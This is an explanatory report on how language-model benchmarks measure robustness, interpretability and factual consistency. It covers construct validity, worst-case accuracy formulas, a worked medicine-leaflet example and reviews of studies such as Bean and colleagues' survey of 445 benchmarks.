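# Measuring robustness, interpretability and factual consistency in language-model benchmarks

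## What the three properties are and how they became things to benchmark

A language-model benchmark is a standardised test for comparing computer models that read and write text. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a fixed point for measuring heights. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) divides a modern benchmark into a test dataset, a task and a metric. The dataset pairs inputs with desired outputs, the task defines what a model has to do with each input, and the metric turns the model's outputs into a score. A leaderboard ranks models by that score, and the top model counts as the state of the art.

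Benchmark items are mainly of interest as evidence of a broader property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its phenomenon, the abstract property it is meant to measure, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Turning a phenomenon into a concrete task and a scoring rule is called operationalisation, and construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score is evidence about the phenomenon. A score of 95% on GSM8K shows that a model solved 95% of those problems, but not necessarily that it reasons well. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that benchmarks for something as broad as "language understanding" cannot cover all of it, because any set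 of items is finite and specific. The paper compares them to a museum that claims to show everything in the world, from the children's book that inspired its title.

### What an average hides

Most benchmarks count right answers. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used only exact matching. Leaderboards then report the average score, which leaves out much of the information in the individual results.

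Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a test correctly, whichever of five wordings the tester uses. It may miss the same tenth of the questions every time. Or each wording may trip it on a different tenth, and then only half of the questions survive all five. Both models score 90%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of items a model gets right under every tested version of the item, tells them apart. Write $c_{ij}=1$ if the model gets version $j$ of item $i$ right and $0$ if it does not. With $N$ items and $k$ versions of each,

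$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}.$$

If the average accuracy over the $k$ versions is $a$, the worst-case accuracy can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 1-k(1-a))$ and $a$.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it correctly. The study took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, produced several paraphrases of each, and ran 13 models with the randomness in their outputs switched off. Accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but for some models up to 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the majority verdict over all the wordings shifted accuracy by half a point, even though about 31% of the questions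 drew different verdicts depending on the wording. The most recent GPT model in the study is GPT-4.1, so by late 2026 these figures describe older models. A newer model's average could hide as much instability or much less, and only repeating the test would show which.

Averages also hide which kinds of item a model fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined two models that decided whether two questions were duplicates. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa. The researchers then wrote small sets of simple cases, each testing one skill. BERT failed 98% of the cases that tested the difference between "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm or after it. RoBERTa failed about a third of those, but it failed nearly 99% of the cases that paired a question in the active voice with the same question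 in the passive.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in skill. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites work by Lewis and colleagues on question-answering benchmarks whose test questions overlapped with the training data. Many models did substantially worse on the questions they could not have memorised.

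### Three properties of one leaflet summary

A model might shorten the leaflet in a medicine box for patients. According to the leaflet, patients may take one tablet every eight hours, at most three a day, and those with kidney disease should ask a doctor first.

Robustness is whether a model's performance holds up when its input changes. One patient's scan of the leaflet might turn "tablet" into "tab1et", and another patient might ask for "the short version" instead of "a summary". When a tester makes a controlled change like this on purpose, it is called a perturbation. Neither change affects the dose, so the summary should still give three a day. Keeping the same answer when the meaning is unchanged is called invariance. Equivariance is changing the answer correctly when the meaning changes, so if the tester edits the leaflet's limit from three to two, the summary should say two. A model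 that ignored the leaflet and gave the usual dose for this type of drug would pass the invariance test but fail the equivariance test.

Wang and colleagues fit these cases into one formula. Developers train a model $f$ on data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and testers draw inputs $x'$ with correct answers $y'$ from a different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Robust accuracy is the expected share of correct answers on those inputs, $\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim\mathcal{D}'}[f(x')=y']$. The new data may come from perturbations or may differ naturally, as when a model trained on leaflets for adults is tested on one for infants. Any difference of either kind between training data and test data is called a distribution shift.

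Definitions of robustness differ on what must stay the same when the input changes. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts an output that stays "stable or correct", while *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) requires accurate and relevant responses. A summariser that writes "four a day" for every version of the leaflet meets the first definition but fails the second because it gives a dangerously wrong dose, so benchmark designers have to state which definition they use. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) requires correct behaviour to persist under all changes within a budget, $d(x,x')\leq\epsilon$, where $d$ measures how far the altered input lies from the original. Choosing $d$ is difficult because a paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning, while changing "three" to "two" replaces one word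 and changes the dose. Software that measures closeness of meaning helps, but different programs give different distances, especially in narrow specialised fields.

A text is factually consistent if it agrees with a given source document, here the leaflet, and factual if it agrees with the facts. Suppose the regulator has cut the limit from three tablets to two since the leaflet was printed. A summary that repeats the limit of three is then consistent with the leaflet but false. Changing the limit to two would make the summary true but inconsistent with the leaflet.

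This happens in real summaries too. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, show a BBC article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. Both the journalist's summary and a model's summary correctly added "2016". Summarisation researchers, including Maynez and colleagues, call agreement with the source "faithfulness". Interpretability researchers use the same word for a property of explanations, and from here on this report uses it only in that second sense.

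Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as any stretch of a summary that the source does not support. It is intrinsic if it garbles what the source contains ("four tablets a day") and extrinsic if it adds something from elsewhere ("store below 25 degrees"). Annotators marked up summaries of 500 articles, produced by the systems of 2020, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also wrong. People still disagree about whether a hallucination is ever acceptable. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that is true and improves the summary, which is reasonable for a sports report but much harder to defend for a medicine leaflet, because a patient can't tell the true additions from the others.

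*Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces how "hallucination" has since come to cover departures from the user's request, from the model's own earlier text and from established fact. *Can I trust AI?* (Bang, 2025) blames inconsistent evaluation on conflating hallucination with factuality. In its broadest usable sense, hallucination is content unsupported by the source or by the facts. A reported hallucination rate means little unless the benchmark specifies which of the two it checks.

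Both checks are hard to apply to long text, which is usually part right and part wrong. The common remedy is to split the text into atomic claims, short statements that a checker can verify one at a time, and report the percentage that pass. For example, "One tablet every eight hours, at most three a day" makes two claims. In a plain percentage, however, a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong storage temperature. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by replying "I don't know" when a patient asks about a herbal remedy that the leaflet leaves out. Plain accuracy gives abstention the same zero as a false reassurance, so Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

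Exact matching doesn't work for scoring summaries, because a good summary can take many forms. People can rate summaries, but it is cheaper to use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of the benchmarks used one at least in part. Researchers also use judge models to check test items. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write their paraphrases and then judge whether each was still a request for the same information. The model was therefore checking its own work, but they also used a second automatic filter and a human check of about 1,250 pairs, in which the annotators confirmed between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

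Interpretability is whether people can know why a model produced an output. The summary opens with the kidney warning, and a pharmacist wants to know why. An explanation tool highlights the leaflet's sentence about kidney disease as the rationale, the part of an input that is offered as the reason for a prediction. But the model may have put the warning first only because it was in bold type. The explanation would then be plausible, because it convinces people and matches the reasons they would give themselves, but it would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

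Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human raters cannot score faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not have needed it. Testing whether explanations make people better at their jobs does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on. The argument is sound within its limits, but it removes testers' easiest source of ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree instead of as a yes or no, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

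The three properties therefore call for different kinds of evidence. To test the leaflet model's robustness, the tester compares outputs with one another. Invariance tests need no answer key, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. To test factual consistency, the tester compares one output with evidence, in this case the leaflet. Interpretability concerns the link between an output and its cause. Reading summaries cannot reveal that link, so the tester has to intervene, for example by removing the bold type and checking whether the kidney warning keeps its place in the summary. A model can do well on any one of these properties and badly on the other two.

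Robustness and consistency are harder to separate in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is "less well defined" for generated text, and they list hallucination as a symptom of poor robustness. Two summaries of the leaflet will rarely match word for word, so someone has to judge whether they mean the same thing, as in a consistency check. If that judgement is poor, a robust model will appear not to be robust.

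### From separate research lines to joint suites

Between about 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers worked largely separately on these problems. The robustness group collected typos, distracting sentences and rewritten questions that broke existing systems. The 2021 survey by Wang and colleagues lists 16 robustness benchmarks across five tasks, from question answering to recognising names, and none of the tasks involves writing longer text. Interpretability research centred on a dispute over whether attention weights, the numbers that show how strongly a model draws on each word of its input, explain anything. The ERASER benchmark of 2019 provided a shared test for rationales. Work on factual consistency developed within summarisation research, where Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE, the standard score for word overlap with a reference summary, tracked consistency less well than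 measures of whether the source implies the summary.

Joint suites, which score a model on several properties at once, followed with HELM in 2022, DecodingTrust in 2023 and TrustLLM in 2024. Interpretability largely dropped out. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out that neither DecodingTrust nor TrustLLM benchmarks explainability, a word many researchers use interchangeably with interpretability. TrustLLM names transparency as a principle but does not operationalise it. Bang divides trust into robustness, human values and the avoidance of hallucination, which also leaves out interpretability. This is probably partly because measuring interpretability requires an intervention, which is hard to fit into a suite that sends prompts and grades replies.

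Gupta and colleagues reviewed all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology, from its first edition in 2021 to its sixth in 2026. One author and two language models labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and the author settled the disagreements. A paper could fall under several headings. Three of their six categories lie close to the properties here:

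| Papers on | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Robustness and adversarial attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |

In the first two years, most systems sorted or ranked text, and trusting one meant being able to audit its decisions. The first widely used chat models appeared in late 2022, and papers on robustness and truthfulness followed in the next edition. Explainability returned in 2026 as mechanistic interpretability, which studies and alters a model's internal components, whereas the earlier work attached explanations to finished predictions.

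These numbers are small and come from one workshop, whose organisers did the counting. They report 11 explainability papers for 2026 in their text but 13 in their table, though either figure is a rebound from two. The categories are also wider than the terms defined above. "Truthfulness" combines factual consistency with factuality and adds work on models' confidence, and "robustness" includes attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules. A comparison with 2,169 papers from four larger conferences found a similar mix of topics, but it pools all the years, so it is weaker evidence for the timing than for the mix.

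Gupta and colleagues draw a stronger lesson from the six years. They argue that tests of outputs systematically miss what goes on inside a model, so evaluations should include probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal state. The cases they collect do show output tests missing things, but probes can also mislead. In a paper from the 2026 edition, Sahoo and colleagues examined probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning with high accuracy, and found that the probes were detecting the format of the task.

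## Stating what a score is meant to show

Sahoo and colleagues examined probes that were highly accurate but detected something other than what they were meant to detect. A benchmark can likewise measure the wrong thing. Its designers can reduce this risk by writing down, before they collect any items, the phenomenon they want to measure, the task, the metric and the claim they hope to base on the score.

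For the leaflet summariser, the phenomenon might be robustness. The task is to summarise 200 leaflets with typos in them, and the metric is the percentage of summaries that give the right dose. The claim is that patients can rely on the model when they scan their own leaflets. To support that claim with the percentage alone, the designers must assume that typos resemble the damage in patients' scans, that a summary with the right dose is also right otherwise, and that these 200 leaflets resemble the ones patients own. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the percentage is correct.

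Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "robustness", and the systematised concept is the one definition a team settles on. The measurement instrument is what the team builds to measure that concept, here the items and the scoring rule. The measurements are the scores of individual outputs. They observe that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) traces validity problems to slippage between these levels. For example, a team might define factual consistency to exclude both garbled and added content, but then ask annotators to mark only the sentences that contradict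 the leaflet. An added sentence such as "Store below 25 degrees" would then pass if the leaflet never mentions storage, because it contradicts nothing there.

A test can also cover too little of the phenomenon it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something unrelated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A robustness test made only of typos has the first fault. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of the second in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The instructions call for a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 items they ran, the stored answer is a two-step route such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions and answers "West" gets no credit, and 47 of the 53 models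 they tested scored zero on all 52 items.

### Kinds of validity

Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity for tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. They gather several kinds of evidence that a test has construct validity, and benchmark designers can do the same.

Face validity is whether a test appears to measure its phenomenon. Giving a summariser misspelled leaflets, for example, looks like a test of robustness. Face validity is weak evidence, because asking people how convincing they find an explanation looks like a test of interpretability but measures plausibility. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important aspects of the phenomenon or, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) puts it, "only an easily measurable subset". A factual-consistency test that checks only numbers would pass a summary that wrongly tells patients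 with kidney disease they need not ask a doctor.

Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles real use. A program that swaps letters at random makes errors that a patient's phone camera may never make. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts a later result, such as whether summarisers with higher consistency scores need fewer corrections from pharmacists over the next six months. A test can have one without the other. Random letter swaps are unrealistic, but scores on them might still predict which model handles bad scans best.

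Convergent and discriminant validity concern how a test's results relate to those of other tests. Two tests of factual consistency provide convergent evidence when they rank the same models in a similar order. If a consistency test ranks models exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does, discriminant evidence is missing, and the test may be measuring what models remember instead of how closely they follow a source.

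Desai and colleagues applied these last two ideas to 56 benchmarks, which they sorted into 11 concepts such as knowledge, reasoning and bias. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable and correlated the model rankings on the remaining 48. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so the two labels hardly separate two abilities. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often correlated only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell, and a model may miss that because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

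None of the 11 concepts is robustness, interpretability or factual consistency, although TruthfulQA appears under knowledge. The results on scoring format still matter for all three properties. When Desai and colleagues asked what made two benchmarks rank models alike, a shared format (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, or a judge model) had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept only 0.138. When they compared only judge-model scoring with everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the benefit of a shared concept disappeared. Two judge-scored tests of factual consistency might therefore agree largely because of how they are scored. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes more generally that indicators can agree because they share a bias or a convention. Agreement supports validity only if there is also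 a substantive reason to think the indicators measure the intended property.

Model size can also make benchmarks agree misleadingly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that size predicts benchmark performance so strongly that statistical methods meant to extract a capability from many scores tend to recover the number of parameters instead. Almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models that range from very small to very large. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general dimension, so their capability concepts may be more distinct than the correlations suggest. Weak correlations are ambiguous too, because two bias benchmarks can disagree when each validly measures something different. A designer who wants convergent evidence for a robustness test would do well to compare models of similar size and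 use at least two scoring formats.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

The review Bean and colleagues published in November 2025 is the broadest check on whether designers do any of this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each.

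Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves only about 41% of all the benchmarks with a stated and widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, which limits ecological validity.

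The reviewers' own agreement limits how much these percentages can bear. Two people independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues report Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $k$ is the number of possible answers, so 0 means no better than random guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate. Kappa was only 0.073 on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, because the two reviewers agreed in 54% of cases. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would have agreed about 66% of the time. Kappa was 0.317 on whether a definition was contested and 0.305 on whether the paper offered evidence of validity. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the 78.2% is a rough estimate and that experts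 find it hard to tell whether a paper defines its phenomenon.

The selection of papers also stops at 2024, excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and misses papers that don't use the search keywords. Only 14 of the papers that matched the search came from 2018 and 2019, so the selection probably leaves out much early work on robustness and summarisation. It probably also includes few interpretability benchmarks. Most tests of faithfulness require access to the model itself, and the reviewers coded only 32 benchmarks as needing that access, compared with 422 that could be scored from outputs alone.

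*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes somewhat further than the review's data support when it concludes that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". The reviewers recorded what papers reported, and a test can be sound even if its designers never defended it. Bean and colleagues themselves examined GSM8K, found several gaps, and still called it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They objected to using its scores to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

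A more recent survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), synthesises 373 studies, up to June 2026, on benchmark validity and the safety of language models. Ulurmak and Kurban see the same problem in both fields: developers optimise a stand-in, such as a benchmark score or a learned reward, which can improve when the property it stands for does not. On this view, a benchmark can lose validity after publication even if its items stay the same, because developers begin to select models by the score and the score comes to reflect that selection. The survey also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to distinguish the models reliably. Ulurmak and Kurban offer their common account as a way to organise hypotheses and do not claim that all the failures share a cause. They recommend reporting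 capability, behavioural robustness and governance disclosure separately, because a single safety score would hide which of them is weak.

### Applying the recommendations

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, the first of which is to define the phenomenon, list what the definition leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately. Robustness nearly always has sub-components, because how well a model handles typos may not predict much about how well it handles paraphrase. If nobody agrees on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what does not count. A designer of consistency tests could specify, for example, that a true statement missing from the leaflet does not count as consistent. Similarly, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft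 guide whose first group of practices covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks.

They also advise designers to measure only the phenomenon. If a consistency test requires answers in a strict data format, the designer should test that formatting skill separately and allow retries, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a false claim. If a task needs background knowledge, the designer should test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores. For the leaflet model, that means asking about the drug without the leaflet, because a model that already knows the dose can produce a consistent summary without using the source.

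Test items should represent the whole range of the task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success there does not predict success with larger numbers. The leaflets a team happens to have on file may also be unrepresentative, perhaps because they all cover common drugs and have tidy layouts. The checklist also asks for variations to which language models are known to be sensitive, such as rewordings. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) adds a useful control, which is to make small edits that barely change a question's wording but reverse its answer. Unlike rewordings, these edits test equivariance, meaning whether the model's answer changes when it should.

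Many robustness tests alter an existing benchmark. For tests that reuse data, Bean and colleagues recommend documenting the changes and reporting scores on the old and new versions side by side. Without the original score, readers cannot tell whether a model failed because of an added typo or would have failed anyway. Reuse also raises the risk of contamination, so they advise checking for it and keeping some items unpublished. A model that has memorised the original questions will seem fragile when the wording changes, but it may actually lack the underlying skill.

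Analysing errors, as they recommend, is the easiest check on all their other recommendations. If most failures on a robustness test are refusals to give medical advice, the test has measured caution rather than robustness. They also recommend statistical comparison, which requires confidence intervals and enough items to detect the difference of interest.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Suppose three teams each want to know which of three models answers patients' questions about leaflets most robustly. One team puts typos into $N$ questions, makes $k$ versions of each, and takes the average accuracy. Another writes five paraphrases of each question and reports worst-case accuracy, $A_{\text{worst}}$, as defined earlier. The remaining team writes $M$ questions about leaflets issued after the models' training ended and reports plain accuracy. With $c$ marking right answers as before, the first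 and last quantities are

$$A_{\text{typo}}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij},\qquad A_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m.$$

The following percentages are invented, but nothing about them is unusual:

| Model | Average under typos | Worst case under paraphrase | Accuracy on newer leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 58 | 80 |
| B | 88 | 79 | 70 |
| C | 84 | 70 | 83 |

Each model scores highest in one column and lowest in another. Model A handles misspellings well, but each paraphrase makes it miss different questions. Model B tends to miss the same questions in every wording, which keeps its worst-case score up, but it answers partly from memory of older leaflets and fails when a new leaflet changes the limit. Model C relies on the leaflet it is given, so it handles new ones well, but it makes mistakes when a drug name is misspelled. The models' averages across the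 three columns are 77, 79 and 79, so averaging hides these differences.

All three teams could publish their result as a "robustness score", and each choice would be defensible. A pharmacy that receives photographed leaflets would care most about the first column. The second matters more where patients phrase things in their own way and one wrong answer is dangerous, and the third matters if the model will stay in service for years.

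Real evaluations show the same dependence on the chosen quantity. Ulurmak and Kurban report a study by Sclar and colleagues that tried 320 prompt formats across 53 tasks. For GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the gap between the best and worst format had a median of 6.4 percentage points but reached 56. Testers could truthfully call the model fairly stable or wildly unstable from the same runs, depending on whether they reported the median or the maximum. Ulurmak and Kurban advise reporting a ranking as dependent on the protocol if reasonable choices of this kind reverse it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the related "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, that small changes to the choice of tasks substantially alter which method appears best.

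### Whether designers may stipulate a definition

If "robust" has several defensible meanings, there is a respectable case for benchmark designers to choose one rather than wait for agreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls that Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game because thinking was hard to define. The paper also applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of contested concepts to intelligence. Such concepts express approval, have several parts and remain open to revision, and rival groups use them in their own favour. "Robustness" and "interpretability" arguably fit this description, so agreement may never come. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites David Schlangen's view that a benchmark task's value depends on how well it tests a stipulated ability under specific conditions. On that view, a team may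 define "robust" as worst-case accuracy over five paraphrases, provided it claims nothing more. Others can then repeat the test, or reject the definition and build a different test.

Bean and colleagues' data lend this some support. Their reviewers found that the claims stayed within the scope of the definition in 435 papers and went beyond it in 18, and the reviewers agreed well on this question (a kappa of 0.854). A contested definition therefore does not usually lead the original authors to overclaim.

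The objection to stipulating a definition is that readers will still take the word in its ordinary sense. A buyer who sees "robustness: 79%" will not assume that the score refers to five paraphrases of questions about leaflets. Eriksson and colleagues collected criticisms of benchmarks, including that those promising to measure contested concepts such as bias and fairness produce "a false sense of certainty". Later users often repeat the label without the definition. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, where it has to stand for bias in general.

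A team can reasonably stipulate a definition when designing a test, but naming the score after it is risky. The team can avoid most of the trouble by publishing "worst-case accuracy over five paraphrases" and leaving the word "robustness" for the discussion. Engineers also needn't choose the definition alone. Wallach and colleagues separate the four levels partly so that people from outside the field can join the debate about concepts. A pharmacist may have no view on scoring code but be well placed to judge whether a missing kidney warning should count as an error. Designers who stipulate a definition must still show that their items and scoring rule fit it. The bAbI items that asked for one word but accepted only two-word answers would be faulty under any definition of reasoning.

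## Testing robustness to harmless changes in wording and format

A misspelled drug name, a question typed in capitals and a stray blank line are harmless changes because the right answer stays the same. To test whether such changes affect the leaflet model, a tester gives it several versions of each question and compares the results. This is probably the easiest robustness test to run, but its results are easy to misread because a poorly reworded question or an overly strict scoring program can make a stable model look unstable.

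### Running the test

The tester first chooses perturbations that fit the claim being tested, such as scanning errors for photographed leaflets. The choice can change the result. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which covers models that control robots from written instructions, includes two sets of reworded instructions, each meant to measure sensitivity to language. The two sets gave conflicting results, so a single score for "language robustness" would have depended on which set the testers used.

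The tester then checks that each altered question still has the stored answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They focused on the riskiest changes: typos, merged words, split words and deleted function words such as "of". For every combination of benchmark and change, three experts judged 35 altered questions and GPT-5 judged 100. GPT-5 rejected only five of the 2,400 questions it judged. The failures occurred when a change damaged words or symbols essential to the question's logic, such as by breaking up a "greater than".

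Versions written by people need the same check. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained small models to cope with rewording and tested them on prompt templates from a public collection. One template showed the model a question about where the Eiffel Tower is and asked what the question was asking for. The expected reply was "other location", which no model could have known without the dataset's list of labels. Sadrieh removed such templates because they lower every model's worst score and make every model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

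Dropping a bad rewrite is safer than fixing it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect first, excluded every rewrite that either of two judges rejected. The researchers also ignored the tested models' answers when deciding which rewrites to keep. Choosing rewrites that made a model fail would have been an adversarial search for bad inputs, which is a different test.

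Finally, the tester runs every version and keeps everything else the same. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) did this to find out which small models were good enough for routine steps inside larger AI systems. It ran each model on each task with the original prompt and three neutral paraphrases, keeping the data, output settings and pass mark fixed. It concluded that anyone who wants to use a borderline model must certify it across several prompts, because a result from one prompt is too fragile.

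### Adding up the results

The runs fill a table with one row per question and one column per version. Its entries are the $c_{ij}$ from before, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The accuracy on version $j$ is the average of its column, $A_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{ij}$. Mean accuracy, spread and relative drop all use these column averages:

$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_j,\qquad S=\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j,\qquad R=\frac{A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{orig}}}.$$

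Here $A_{\text{orig}}$ is the accuracy on the original wording, and $A_{\text{pert}}$ is the average accuracy on the altered wordings. Worst-case accuracy, $A_{\text{worst}}$, counts a row as correct only if every answer in it is correct.

Suppose a tester puts ten questions about a leaflet to a model in three wordings, with these results:

| Questions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
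| Six | right | right | right |
| One | right | right | wrong |
| One | right | wrong | right |
| One | right | wrong | wrong |
| One | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The model gives 23 right answers out of 30, so its mean accuracy is 76.7%. The spread is 20 points. If wording 1 is the original, the relative drop is (90 − 70)/90, or about 22%. Worst-case accuracy is 60%, because the model answers only six of the ten questions correctly under all three wordings. This is lower than its accuracy on any single wording because the questions it gets wrong under wordings 2 and 3 are partly different.

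A tester could truthfully describe this model as 90%, 77%, 70% or 60% accurate. Testers also need to report the baseline accuracy with the relative drop, because a fall from 90% to 70% and a fall from 45% to 35% are both a relative drop of about 22%, although the model loses twice as many correct answers in the first.

### HELM and the difficulty with long answers

HELM, the joint suite of 2022, uses the worst case. For each item, its designers applied a set of transformations and kept the model's lowest score across them. If $x_{ij}$ is version $j$ of item $i$, $y_{ij}$ the right answer to that version and $s$ the scoring rule, the robustness score is

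$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\,s\big(f(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big).$$

With right-or-wrong scoring this is the same as $A_{\text{worst}}$, but the formula also covers tasks that give partial credit.

To test invariance, HELM used mild changes like those real users make, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings, so $y_{ij}$ is the same for every version. Equivariance was harder to test because no general method can alter a text and also supply the new correct answer. HELM therefore used contrast sets, in which a dataset's creators edit its items by hand, for instance by changing a few words to make a favourable film review hostile. Suitable sets existed for only two of HELM's main tasks, one on yes-or-no questions about a passage and one on film reviews, so its robustness results cover invariance much more thoroughly than equivariance.

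The designers left summarisation out of the robustness tests because they had no uniform way to specify how the reference text should change when the input does, and they doubted that the resulting scores would be valid. For example, if a scanning error turns "kidney" into "kidmey" in the leaflet, a good summary might correct the word, or it might leave it out and tell the patient to check the original. Both differ from the stored reference summary, which would lower a score based on word overlap.

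A checklist avoids part of this problem. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) included a medical benchmark called AMEGA, which has 135 open questions and 1,337 weighted criteria for marking the answers. An answer can use any wording that meets the criteria. The same approach would work for the leaflet, with one criterion for the dose and another for the kidney warning. However, a judge model applies AMEGA's criteria, and the judge's mistakes can look like brittleness in the model being tested.

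### How much wording and format matter

The evidence from before 2025 comes from models that are now old, but some of the effects were very large. FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues' study of prompt formats, varied only features that carry no meaning, such as separators, capitals and spacing. According to Sadrieh, the largest gap between two equivalent formats was 76 accuracy points. Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and collected more than 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. Paraphrasing changed the models' rankings as well as their scores, so a leaderboard that used a single instruction for each task could have had a different winner with a different wording.

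Larger models were not reliably more consistent across prompts. Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version, even though average performance improved.

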